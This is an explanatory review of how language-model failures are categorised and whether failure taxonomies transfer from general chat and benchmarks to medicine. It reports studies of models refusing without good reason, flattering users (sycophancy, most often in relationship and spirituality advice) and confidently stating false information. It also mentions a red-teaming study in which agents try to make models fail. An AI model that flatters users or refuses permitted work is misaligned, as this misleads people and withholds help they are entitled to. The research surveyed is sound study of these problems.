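# Do failure categories for language models transfer from one field of use to another?

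## What is a failure category, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

Language models are computer programs that write text. People use them to summarise patient records, draft legal briefs, look for security holes and answer everyday questions, and the models make mistakes in all of these jobs. Researchers sort the mistakes into named groups, such as "omission" (the model left out something the task required) or "hallucination" (the model presented something false or unsupported as fact). A failure taxonomy is an organised list of such groups, with rules for deciding which mistake belongs where. Medicine, law, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and general chat each have their own taxonomies. Making one takes a lot of careful reading, so a hospital would like to know whether it can use a taxonomy made for chatbots or has to make its own.

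Citing a real source for a claim it does not support is usually called misattribution. Suppose a doctor asks a model for the right dose of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys, and the model gives a figure and cites a real clinical guideline that doesn't contain it. Suppose a lawyer then asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and the model cites a real judgment for a rule that the court never laid down. Both answers are misattributions, but they may still be different kinds of failure.

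The two mistakes look alike on the page but may have had different causes. Perhaps the hospital's search tool fetched an old edition of the guideline and the model filled the gap with a guess, while the lawyer's model had the whole judgment and mistook the losing side's argument for the court's ruling. Loading the current guideline would fix the doctor's problem but not the lawyer's. Whether the two mistakes belong to the same category therefore depends on whether we classify mistakes by how they look or by what caused them.

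### Events, labels, causes and remedies

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things that people who analyse errors often confuse. A failure event is a single observed case, such as one bad answer given to a doctor. A label is the name a researcher gives that event. A latent failure mode is whatever underlies the event, which the label only approximates. A remedy is a fix, such as a search tool, a calculator, or a filter that blocks badly formed output. Researchers can observe events and choose labels, but they can't observe latent failure modes, and Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has measured how closely the published labels match them.

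Labels also depend on how specific their maker wanted them to be. A researcher could reasonably group both misattributions with invented dates under "factual error", or give them separate labels, "wrong edition" and "wrong part of the right document".

Sorting failures by symptom can be easy but lead some engineers to the wrong fix. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, studied gateways, the software that passes an application's requests on to several companies' models. They considered sorting failures by symptom but rejected the idea because two unrelated faults there both produce error 429, the code for "too many requests". In one, a hundred programs all retry at the same moment after a brief outage and overwhelm the provider. The fix is to make each program wait a random time before retrying. In the other, a counter of active requests never goes back down after an error, so the gateway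 keeps rejecting requests that it has room for. Engineers then need to fix the counter.

The same thing happens with agents, which are language models that act in several steps using tools. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have sent back garbage that the agent didn't check. In public bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, Li, Bahsoon and Chen found 771 failures at the point where an agent acts through its tools. They traced 61% of them to something outside the agent and 39% to the agent itself. They then examined 50 of these failures and found 17 with a visible fix. Ten of the 17 had outside causes, and developers had fixed all ten outside the agent. The other seven came from the agent, and developers had fixed four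 of them in the agent. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that the symptom alone is a poor guide to the repair.

One remedy can also fix failures that have different labels. Arbuzov and colleagues note that letting a model run Python code removes errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list handling and dates, which a typical taxonomy would list separately.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) think there is no hidden, correct taxonomy of failures to discover. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, they built a system that derives a taxonomy from an agent's own records, and they deliberately avoid saying that it "infers" one because that would suggest a correct taxonomy already exists. On their view, the question is only whether a list from one field is useful in another. If Arbuzov and colleagues are right instead, medicine and law could share a failure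 mode even where their labels differ, and whether they do is a question of fact. Most practical tests look the same on either view, since researchers can measure only agreement, detection and repair.

### How people build the lists

Some taxonomies start from a theory of where things can go wrong. After running into two puzzling bugs of their own, Pandey and Singh drew a grid that crossed five layers of the serving system, from the network up to cost control, with whether a failure sets off ordinary alarms or passes silently. They had five documented failures to put in the grid's ten cells. They kept a layer for the model's own behaviour although they had no well-documented case for it. An empty cell can show people where to look for failures, but it may also describe a kind of failure that doesn't exist, and the grid gives no way to tell which.

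Most handmade lists of failure categories start from the failures themselves. The usual method is grounded theory, which comes from the social sciences. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, describes its steps. In open coding, the researcher gives each raw observation a short description. In constant comparison, the researcher compares new cases with the existing descriptions and revises the descriptions. Axial coding then groups the descriptions into larger categories. *AgentRx* (2026) used much the same method on traces, the recorded steps of an agent's run. Annotators read traces step by step and, wherever something went wrong, wrote down the step number, a short description and a reason. They merged related descriptions into categories, fixed the definitions, and used them to label the remaining traces.

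Freezing the categories matters a good deal when testing for transfer. If researchers keep adjusting them while reading failures from a new field, the list will end up fitting that field, and they'll have learned little about whether the original list did.

The coders also have to decide what to sort by, such as symptoms or causes. Li and colleagues merged labels that named the same mechanism, and split failures that looked alike when the cause, the diagnostic signal or the remedy differed. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, instead read 385 faults from agent software and kept separate lists of 34 fault types, 12 symptom categories and 12 root cause categories. A list of symptoms from one field will hardly match a list of causes from another, even if the models in both fields fail in exactly the same ways.

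More recently, researchers have had a language model do the sorting. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) give an analyst model the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and correct answers from other models. This model sets out what a right answer needed, finds the first major error and writes a short label for it. A model then groups the labels into categories, revises the categories with each new batch of labels, and assigns every error to one of them. This is much faster than reading by hand, so they could cover about 7,000 failures from 83 models.

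The drawback is that each label rests on a model's guess about why another model went wrong. As a check, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had a judge model choose between the assigned category and a random one, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. A random alternative is often easy to reject, so this check is better at catching badly wrong labels than slightly wrong ones. *Reading, Not Thinking* relied only partly on a model. GPT-5.2 did the open coding and the comparison, while people reviewed every change and did the final grouping.

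The categories depend on which failures were collected, whoever sorts them. Li and colleagues collected failures from research papers and from bug reports on GitHub. Failures of outside services made up 2.8% of the cases from papers and 26.3% of those from GitHub, although both sources covered broadly the same kind of system. A list for medicine and a list for law can differ that much simply because their makers used different sources.

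### Four kinds of transfer

"This category transfers" can mean at least four things:

- Label transfer: people can apply categories from one field consistently to failures in another.
- Detector transfer: a test or automatic check that finds a failure in one field also finds it in another.
- Remedy transfer: a fix that reduces a failure in one field also reduces it in another.
- Score transfer: results in one field predict error rates, or the ranking of models, in another.

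A failure label can transfer between fields even when a detector for that failure does not. In the misattribution examples, two doctors would probably agree that the guideline case deserves the label, and two lawyers would agree about the judgment, so the label transfers. The hospital could have a checker that searches the cited document for a sentence supporting the model's claim. This works well on guidelines, where nearly every sentence is the issuing body's own advice. But a judgment also includes the losing side's arguments, and sometimes the view of a judge who was outvoted, so the checker can find a matching sentence there and pass a misattributed answer.

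A remedy can transfer between fields even when no category label does. A medical list might include "dosing error" and a legal list "missed filing deadline", which are different categories. But if bad arithmetic causes both, letting the model run code will reduce them both.

A ranking of models can transfer from one field to another even if their error rates don't. Suppose one model misattributes 2% of its medical citations and 10% of its legal ones, while another misattributes 4% and 20%. Someone could use the medical results to pick the better model for law, but if they expected its error rate to stay at 2%, they would be off by a factor of five.

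Any categories that apply in every field without being redefined form a common core. Categories that make sense only with a field's own rules, sources or roles, such as "relied on an overruled case", form a local layer. The core could easily be large for labels and small for detectors, so anyone who claims there is a common core needs to specify what it is a core of. Label transfer is by far the easiest to test, since it takes only some annotators and a collection of failures, but a good result there is not evidence for the other three kinds of transfer.

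### Coverage, agreement and overlap

Researchers measure label transfer in three main ways. The first is coverage, the share of observed failures that fit a category other than "other". If a medical team applies a taxonomy of chat failures to 200 of its own failures and puts 50 of them under "other", coverage is 75%.

Coverage depends on how failures are counted and how categories are defined. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues placed only one of 7,049 failures under "other", which would put coverage above 99.9%. They report 95.2% because they also counted as uncovered the cases with too little information to analyse and those in rare or uninformative categories that they had left out of the final list. Vague categories also raise coverage. Li and colleagues have a catch-all category for failures that clearly came from outside the agent but whose details are unknown. It contains 6.4% of their GitHub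 cases, which count as covered even though the label adds little information.

How many failures a list covers also depends on the new material. Without changing their list, Li and colleagues could place 68 of 69 failures from later research papers. They also compared their GitHub cases with MAST, a 2025 list of fourteen ways that systems of cooperating agents fail, and 63% of the cases belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. MAST's developers mostly studied how agents coordinate, while many of the GitHub failures involve tools and outside services.

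A category that fits is not much use if two people apply it differently. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two annotators corrected for what they'd reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark half of 100 answers as misattributions and agree on 80 of the 100. If they had each marked half at random, they would agree on about 50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare. If each annotator marks only 10 answers in 100, chance agreement rises to 0.82, because both leave most answers unmarked. The same 80% agreement then gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

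Kappa depends on the annotators' instructions as much as on the category. Two of Shah and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.32 when they first decided which software projects counted as agent systems. After they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria, they reached 0.83 on the same projects. So a low kappa in a new field may only mean that nobody has written good rules for that field yet.

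A high kappa shows that annotators use the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct. Cemri and colleagues say so explicitly about their own test, which accepts a new taxonomy once four model annotators reach an average kappa of 0.75 on held-out traces. To check correctness, they compared labels from a panel of models with labels from four software experts and got 0.725, though only at the level of broad areas such as planning or reasoning.

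Researchers compare two whole lists using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of categories the lists share divided by the number of distinct categories across both. This overlap depends on how broad the categories are, even when the models' behavior stays the same. Suppose a medical list has 10 categories and a legal list has 8, with 3 in common. There are 10 + 8 − 3 = 15 distinct categories, so the overlap is 3/15 = 0.20, which looks like strong evidence that each field needs its own list. If we merge each list into 5 broad families, 4 of which appear in both, there are 6 distinct families and the overlap rises to 4/6 = 0.67. Cemri and colleagues found the same effect in real lists from six domains, where the mean overlap was 0.14 between the full taxonomies and 0.50 once they had reduced them to broad families.

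If we keep merging categories, each list ends up with a single category called "wrong", and any two fields overlap completely. The categories stop being much help with repairs well before that point. For example, a broad category called "sourcing problems" would include both the doctor's case and the lawyer's, but neither the hospital nor the law firm could tell from it what to fix.

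## How do language models fail in general chat and on general benchmarks?

We need to compare a medical or legal list of failures with general lists to tell whether it is specific to its field. Some researchers built general lists from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Others used real conversations or news reports, and their lists look quite different.

### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

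The broadest list of benchmark failures is ErrorAtlas, by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. They got its 17 categories by running ErrorMap, their method for sorting wrong answers with an analyst model, on 35 datasets.

One question in a medical dataset asked what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. The reference answer gave the active ingredient, tolcapone, and more than a dozen inactive ones such as talc. GPT-4o named tolcapone, then explained how the drug works and what its risks are. The analyst model listed what a correct answer needed and checked GPT-4o's answer against each requirement, quoting the answer as evidence. It found the inactive ingredients missing and labelled the error "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

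Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count only the first major error because later mistakes often follow from it. This probably undercounts errors that tend to come late, such as working out the right result and then picking the wrong option.

To keep the work manageable, they sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. They report these shares:

| ErrorAtlas category | What the model did | Share of errors | Datasets (of 35) |
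|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Left out something the task asked for | 15.6% | 31 |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstood the task | 11.5% | 27 |
| Logical reasoning error | Drew a wrong inference | 9.1% | 25 |
| Incorrect identification | Mislabelled a thing or concept | 9.0% | 21 |
| Computation error | Calculated wrongly | 8.5% | 22 |
| Output formatting error | Broke a formatting rule | 7.7% | 23 |
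| Irrelevant or extraneous content | Added unneeded material | 7.1% | 24 |
| Factual error | Gave false or invented facts | 5.7% | 22 |
| Incomplete reasoning | Skipped a needed explanation or proof step | 5.0% | 17 |
| Counting or enumeration error | Missed or double-counted cases | 4.7% | 11 |
| Answer selection error | Chose the wrong option | 4.4% | 16 |
| Naming or symbol error | Used a wrong name or symbol | 3.2% | 18 |
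| Tool or API usage error | Called a software tool wrongly | 2.8% | 16 |
| Unit conversion error | Converted units wrongly | 1.8% | 12 |
| Inappropriate refusal | Refused without good reason | 1.4% | 8 |
| False positive detection | Reported an error that wasn't there | 1.0% | 8 |
| Error detection failure | Missed an existing error | 0.7% | 6 |

Omission errors rank first, and 82 of the 83 models made them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found hardly any earlier work on omission outside retrieval research, though there is plenty on hallucination and faulty reasoning.

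Omission's rank depends on the questions, though. On three hard exams (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), logical errors made up 35% of failures and omissions only 8%. The paper also has a second list, supposedly in order of frequency, that starts with logical errors. Omission is common, but it may not be the most common failure.

The category is also broad, covering failures that may need different fixes. In another example, a Gemini model found all three solutions to an equation but put only one in its final answer. Having the model check its answer against its working might fix that, but it wouldn't have supplied the ingredients of Tasmar.

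### How general is ErrorAtlas?

None of the 17 names mentions medicine, law or any other field, partly because the grouping prompt instructs the model to choose names that reflect "core capabilities, not domain-specific contexts". Its example is to write "Factual Error" instead of "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". This instruction is reasonable for a list meant for comparing models across fields, but it makes the list weak evidence that models fail in the same ways in every field.

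Field-specific names reappeared anyway at finer levels of detail. A group called "Legal/Regulatory Rule Misapplication" is two levels below "logical reasoning error". When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt and used a larger sample, they also got a new category called "Domain Knowledge Misapplication".

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), by contrast, draws fifteen categories from earlier literature and makes "domain mismatch" one of them. This category covers answers that are coherent but shallow or irrelevant because the field is unfamiliar to the model. A flawed answer about anatomy could therefore be a domain mismatch on this list and a factual error on another.

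The choice of datasets also limits what the list can show. Fourteen of the 35 test whether a model calls software tools correctly, eight are medical, five test general abilities, four use tables and four test programming. None is devoted to law, cybersecurity or intelligence analysis. No category appeared in all 35 datasets, although the samples from some may have been too small to include the rarer categories.

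Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured the 95.2% coverage on the same failures they had used to make the list, so we still don't know how much the list would cover in a new field.

The labels are less stable than the 92% accuracy suggests. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 25 pairs, the two labels described different errors. When they also rebuilt the list with a smaller model and half as many failures, they recovered only 52% of the original categories and found no counterpart for "factual error".

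Finally, many of the models are old, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B, all from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the shares are probably out of date even if the categories still make sense.

### Contradicting a source and adding to it

When a model works from a document, a single category for factual errors or hallucinations can hide an important difference between contradicting the document and adding to it. Suppose a hospital's discharge note lists a drug dose of 20 mg a day. A model's summary contradicts the note if it gives the dose as 40 mg, and adds to the note if it gives the dose as 20 mg "with food" when the note never mentions food. Researchers often call the contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and the addition an extrinsic one.

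Anyone who has the note can catch the contradiction by comparing the two texts. The addition may well be true, but checking it requires another source. Whether the addition is a failure depends on the task. Someone asking a chatbot for advice might welcome it, while a hospital might forbid summaries from adding anything. In open chat, the model often has no source document, so its answer can contradict only the facts.

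ErrorAtlas defines a factual error as inaccurate or fabricated information, so a true but unsupported addition isn't one. It might count as extraneous content, or not count at all. Counts of "hallucinations" from two fields can therefore cover different errors.

### Current models on easy questions

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

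Their main score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from c. Multiplying this over the four questions gives the family's score. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers. It has five correct answers on one question, so its score there is 5/15, and its score for the whole family is 0.33 even though 96% of its answers were right.

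Small differences in ordinary accuracy therefore become large differences in the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the family score, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% and 63.0%. Every model could solve at least one question in nearly every family, so the problem was mostly inconsistency within families. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from those it failed only sometimes. A list like ErrorAtlas doesn't record that difference, since a wrong answer gets the same label whether the model gives it once in six tries or every time.

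Failing one question also only weakly predicted failing its close variants. Among the top 12 models, most families of variants with any failure had just one troublesome question. So a model can pass one test of a category and fail another that looks almost identical.

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause. Misreading an image accounted for 73%, mostly through misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model being tested missed a changed detail in a familiar question, for example by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle. A second model chose the same cause as Claude in 84% of cases (kappa 0.81), though the researchers only spot-checked the labels by hand.

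ErrorAtlas has no category for misreading a picture, because its datasets are text. Miscounting a row of mugs in a picture could go under "counting error", but that would group it with mistakes that need a different remedy. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. More reasoning seems to help far more with counting in text than in pictures.

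The 73% figure applies more to this exam than to everyday use, because well over half of the questions include an image and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

### Failures in real conversations

Benchmark tasks are usually clearly stated and end after one answer, but real users are often vague and ask follow-up questions. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), the largest study of this kind, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

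Potts and Sudhof sorted these invisible failures into eight patterns, whose definitions also appear in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026):

- Confidence trap: the model gives wrong information confidently and the user accepts it.
- Silent mismatch: the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that nobody objects.
- Drift: the answers move away from what the user wanted.
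- Death spiral: the user keeps correcting the model and gets much the same output back.
- Contradiction unravel: the model contradicts its earlier statements without admitting it.
- Walkaway: the user leaves abruptly with the problem unsolved.
- Partial recovery: the model or the user notices a problem, but they only partly fix it.
- Mystery failure: something went wrong for no visible reason.

Several of these patterns depend on what the user does, so a set of single questions can't reveal them. They are also harder to establish. The walkaway was the most common pattern, but someone who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed. Users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, and among longer conversations the invisible share fell to 50%.

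The two labelling models also agreed more on the patterns when they worked from a shared summary of the warning signs in each conversation (kappa of 0.81) than when they read the conversations themselves (kappa of 0.52).

Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the opening messages to four newer models, including GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, but the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap remained the most common patterns. This test used only single messages, so it can't show whether newer models still drift or repeat themselves in long conversations.

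*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, along with notes on what each student had wanted and whether they got it. By the students' accounts, 45 of the conversations failed. The most common cause was a misread request (15 cases), while factual errors caused 7. In 11 cases the student was unhappy but the researchers couldn't tell why. If we count those as "other", the study's list of causes covers 34 of the 45 failures, or 76%.

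Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. People also ask follow-up questions because the first answer was bad, so the difference doesn't mean that long conversations cause failures. The rates are also rough because the students chose which conversations to submit.

Misread intent appears on nearly all of these lists. "Specification misinterpretation" is second in ErrorAtlas, and users of voice models complained of misunderstood intent in 13.2% of the 621 cases in *Putting HUMANS first* (2026). Misread intent is therefore a good candidate for a common core, at least as a label. Omission has no category of its own in either chat study, perhaps because users don't notice what is missing without a reference answer. The voice users' most common complaint, a robotic way of speaking (42.8%), has no category in ErrorAtlas.

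Failure categories for classroom chatbots can include both general and local patterns. *EduWild* (2026) labelled 900 conversations between students and chatbots that teachers had set up. One of its 29 codes is for repeating an explanation after the student has said "I still don't get it", which resembles a death spiral. Another is for grading work by generic criteria instead of the teacher's rubric, and labellers need the rubric to apply it.

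Benchmarks with fixed answers also tend to miss sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic looked for it in Claude conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance. Its classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes on a weblog. The rate on relationship questions halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and other topics improved too.

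Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test called ELEPHANT, which also counts softened criticism and accepting the user's framing. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so an apparent difference in sycophancy between two fields may only be due to different definitions.

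### Public incidents

News reports show a different mix of failures. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 publicly reported incidents into 14 failure modes, allowing more than one per incident. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents, many involving faked images, video or voices. Hallucination, which they define as false, misleading or inaccurate claims presented as fact, appeared in 56.

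These counts are weak evidence of how often models fail, since journalists are more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than a bad summary. Many of the incidents also aren't failure events in the sense used here, because the model did the task it was given, as when a fraudster asks for a fake voice and gets one.

Unlike the benchmark lists, the incident list includes the person who relies on the answer. In several cases, people presented false AI-generated information in court. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues coded such cases both as hallucination and as "improper use", because the model had produced the falsehood and the user hadn't checked it.

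## How do language models fail in medicine?

Clinical lists of failures use many of the same terms as general ones, including hallucination, omission and faulty reasoning. The main difference is that many clinical lists also grade errors by the harm they could do to a patient. Researchers usually make each list for one task, such as writing up a consultation or explaining a test result, and the task affects what counts as an error.

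### Errors in consultation notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues sorted the errors GPT-4 made when it wrote clinical notes from transcripts of primary care consultations (*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, 2025). They all worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing tool, and wanted to learn which changes to the tool made its notes safer. Two doctors compared each of 450 notes with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

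In this scheme, a hallucination is any text that the transcript doesn't support, and there are four types. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has a sore knee and headaches and is allergic to penicillin.

- Fabrication: the note contains something nobody said, such as an order for a knee X-ray.
- Negation: the note denies a relevant fact, for example by stating that she has no allergies.
- Causality: the note gives a cause that nobody suggested, such as stress for the headaches.
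- Contextual error: the note mixes unrelated topics, for example by describing the headaches as a symptom of the knee injury.

Fabrications made up 43% of the 191 hallucinations, negations 30%, contextual errors 17% and causality errors 10%.

Asgari and colleagues treated omissions as a separate class and divided them by the part of the consultation left out: the current problem, the patient's background (past illnesses, medicines, family and social history), or the explanation and plan. These divisions come from the way doctors organise a note, so they are specific to medicine, unlike the category "fabrication".

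The doctors marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They marked 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of omissions, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That holds for a single error, but omissions were far more common, with 1,712 in total, so the notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

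The study's rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions make the two errors look closer in frequency than they are. The hallucination rate is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, many of which did not belong in a note.

### The same list in a Japanese hospital

Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied these categories at a general hospital in Kyoto. A commercial AI service there drafts a summary of each rehabilitation patient's records, which a therapist then corrects. Nakano and Imura, both physiotherapists, checked 11 drafts and found 19 hallucinations and one omission:

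| Type | Errors | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 12 | 5 |
| Fabrication | 6 | 5 |
| Causality | 1 | 0 |
| Negation | 0 | 0 |
| Omission | 1 | 1 |

Every error fitted a category, but the "contextual" errors in Kyoto were of a different kind. Most were old information given as current, such as an early assessment score reported as the patient's latest. This mistake is more likely with the record of a whole hospital stay, which contains many superseded values, than with a transcript of a single consultation. The remedy would probably differ too, since a model can avoid this error by checking dates. "Contextual error" therefore can't belong to a common core of categories, even one for medicine alone.

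Nakano and Imura also changed the severity grading. Asgari and colleagues had graded errors as major or minor, and also on a five-level scale from minor upset to the death of several patients. Nakano and Imura dropped the five-level scale because a rehabilitation summary is unlikely to lead directly to a death. They kept the split between major and minor, but counted an error as major if it could cause problems with rehabilitation planning, risk management or handover.

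The fabrications were mostly illnesses the patient didn't have, or diagnoses that the model had inferred from symptoms. Five of the six were major, which is worrying, though six is a very small number. The single omission is also hard to interpret, because the two raters checked each statement in the draft against the records, which works well for finding additions but can easily miss what the draft left out. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the doctors had also gone through the transcripts sentence by sentence.

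### A list for health questions

Answering a health question is a different job from summarising a record, because there may be no source document to compare the answer with. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, made a list for this job as part of a wider "red-teaming" study, in which software agents deliberately try to make models fail. They divide medical hallucination into seven categories:

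1. False or outdated medical facts.
2. Wrong, misrepresented or invented citations.
3. Faulty medical reasoning.
4. Ignoring, distorting or inventing details of the context provided.
5. Harmful or unsafe recommendations.
6. Failure to follow instructions.
7. Other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex.

"Hallucination" is much broader here than in the Tortus study. A model that ignores an allergy mentioned in the question has hallucinated under category 4, whereas Asgari and colleagues would call that an omission. The categories also overlap, because category 5 classifies errors by their consequences while the others classify them mostly by their content. An outdated and dangerous dose therefore fits both 1 and 5. Most of the list isn't specific to medicine and would also apply to tax advice if we deleted the word "medical".

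Pan and colleagues built a detector with one agent for each category, and the detector reached 81.9% accuracy on 260 test cases. It found hallucinations in 62.6% of answers from nine proprietary models and 72.5% of answers from six open ones. The most common type was false or outdated facts. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had picked prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always hallucinated.

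### Grading errors by harm

A list of error types gives equal weight to an invented reference and an invented treatment, although only the treatment is likely to hurt anybody. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, measured how much this matters in orthodontics. They asked five models 100 questions. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up brand of bracket, so any answer that described it in detail had to be wrong.

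Their categories are specific to the specialty: unverifiable citations, fabricated appliances, fabricated clinical protocols, misattributed discoveries, outdated clinical knowledge, unsupported numbers, and failure to question a false premise. They then graded the errors by what a clinician who believed the answer might do. A fabricated protocol, outdated knowledge, or a wrong number could change a patient's treatment. A fabricated appliance would waste the clinician's time and money. An unverifiable citation makes the answer harder to check but doesn't change the advice.

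Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could change treatment. Models also differed less in their rates of these clinically consequential errors (10% to 16%) than in their hallucination rates (73% to 100%). Citations account for much of the difference in hallucination rates. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, about half of which couldn't be found, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, about a sixth of which couldn't be found.

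The five models may still differ in safety, because with 100 questions the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. Allaf and Ozcan also chose the severity grades themselves. When they tried other reasonable boundaries, hallucinations were between 2.1 and 7.9 times as common as consequential errors, so "sevenfold" is near the top of the range. Of the 449 answers counted as hallucinated, 78 were included only because the software had failed to complete a citation check. Without them, the rate is 74%, still far above 13%.

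Most errors also seem to be fairly harmless when nobody is trying to trick the model. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 real visits. Two thirds of the summaries contained at least one error. A doctor scored each error's potential for harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death), and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, GPT-4 filled in a redacted passage by saying that a patient with a migraine had vertigo, probably caused by a stroke.

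In this study, hallucinations were the least harmful type of error on average, at 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations more harmful than omissions, which may be partly because the two studies define hallucinations differently. Williams and colleagues call an error a hallucination only if the correct information is nowhere in the original note. If a test is negative in the note but positive in the summary, they record an inaccuracy. Asgari and colleagues count such contradictions as hallucinations and consider negations the most concerning type. In addition, fifteen of GPT-4's hallucinations were guesses at words removed to protect patients' privacy, which wouldn't happen with a complete note.

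The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone notices it. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) borrows a risk-analysis method that rates each way a process can fail by how often it happens, how severe it is and how easily people can detect it. A panel of eight experts drew up 14 failure modes for AI-written summaries, and reviewers tried them on 36 discharge summaries from the Geneva University Hospitals. Agreement among reviewers improved between two rounds, to "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying the failure mode and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. The summaries came from only four patients, so we don't know how well the list covers other cases.

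### Why omissions matter so much

Omissions are hard to detect because there is nothing on the page to check. A doctor who reads an odd dose can look it up, but a plan that lacks an important test still looks complete.

The largest body of evidence comes from Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark that they have since expanded. They started from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients. For 100 such cases, they listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug or arranging a follow-up. Three doctors then rated each action for that case from 1 to 9:

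- If an action scored 7 or more, leaving it out is an error of omission.
- If it scored 3 or less, recommending it is an error of commission.
- Scores of 4 to 6 are uncertain, and carry no penalty either way.

An error counts as severe only if the model leaves out something all three doctors rated 9 or recommends something all three rated 1. Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

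Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It would get full marks on a test that checked only for false or dangerous statements, because it makes none. But on NOHARM, it risks severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they evaluated.

The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the automatic grader often recorded an omission when a model implied an action without stating it. Many of the missing items were also advice to the patient or follow-up arrangements. A specialist might leave these to the colleague who asked the question, although the instructions did ask for them. Still, the grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78).

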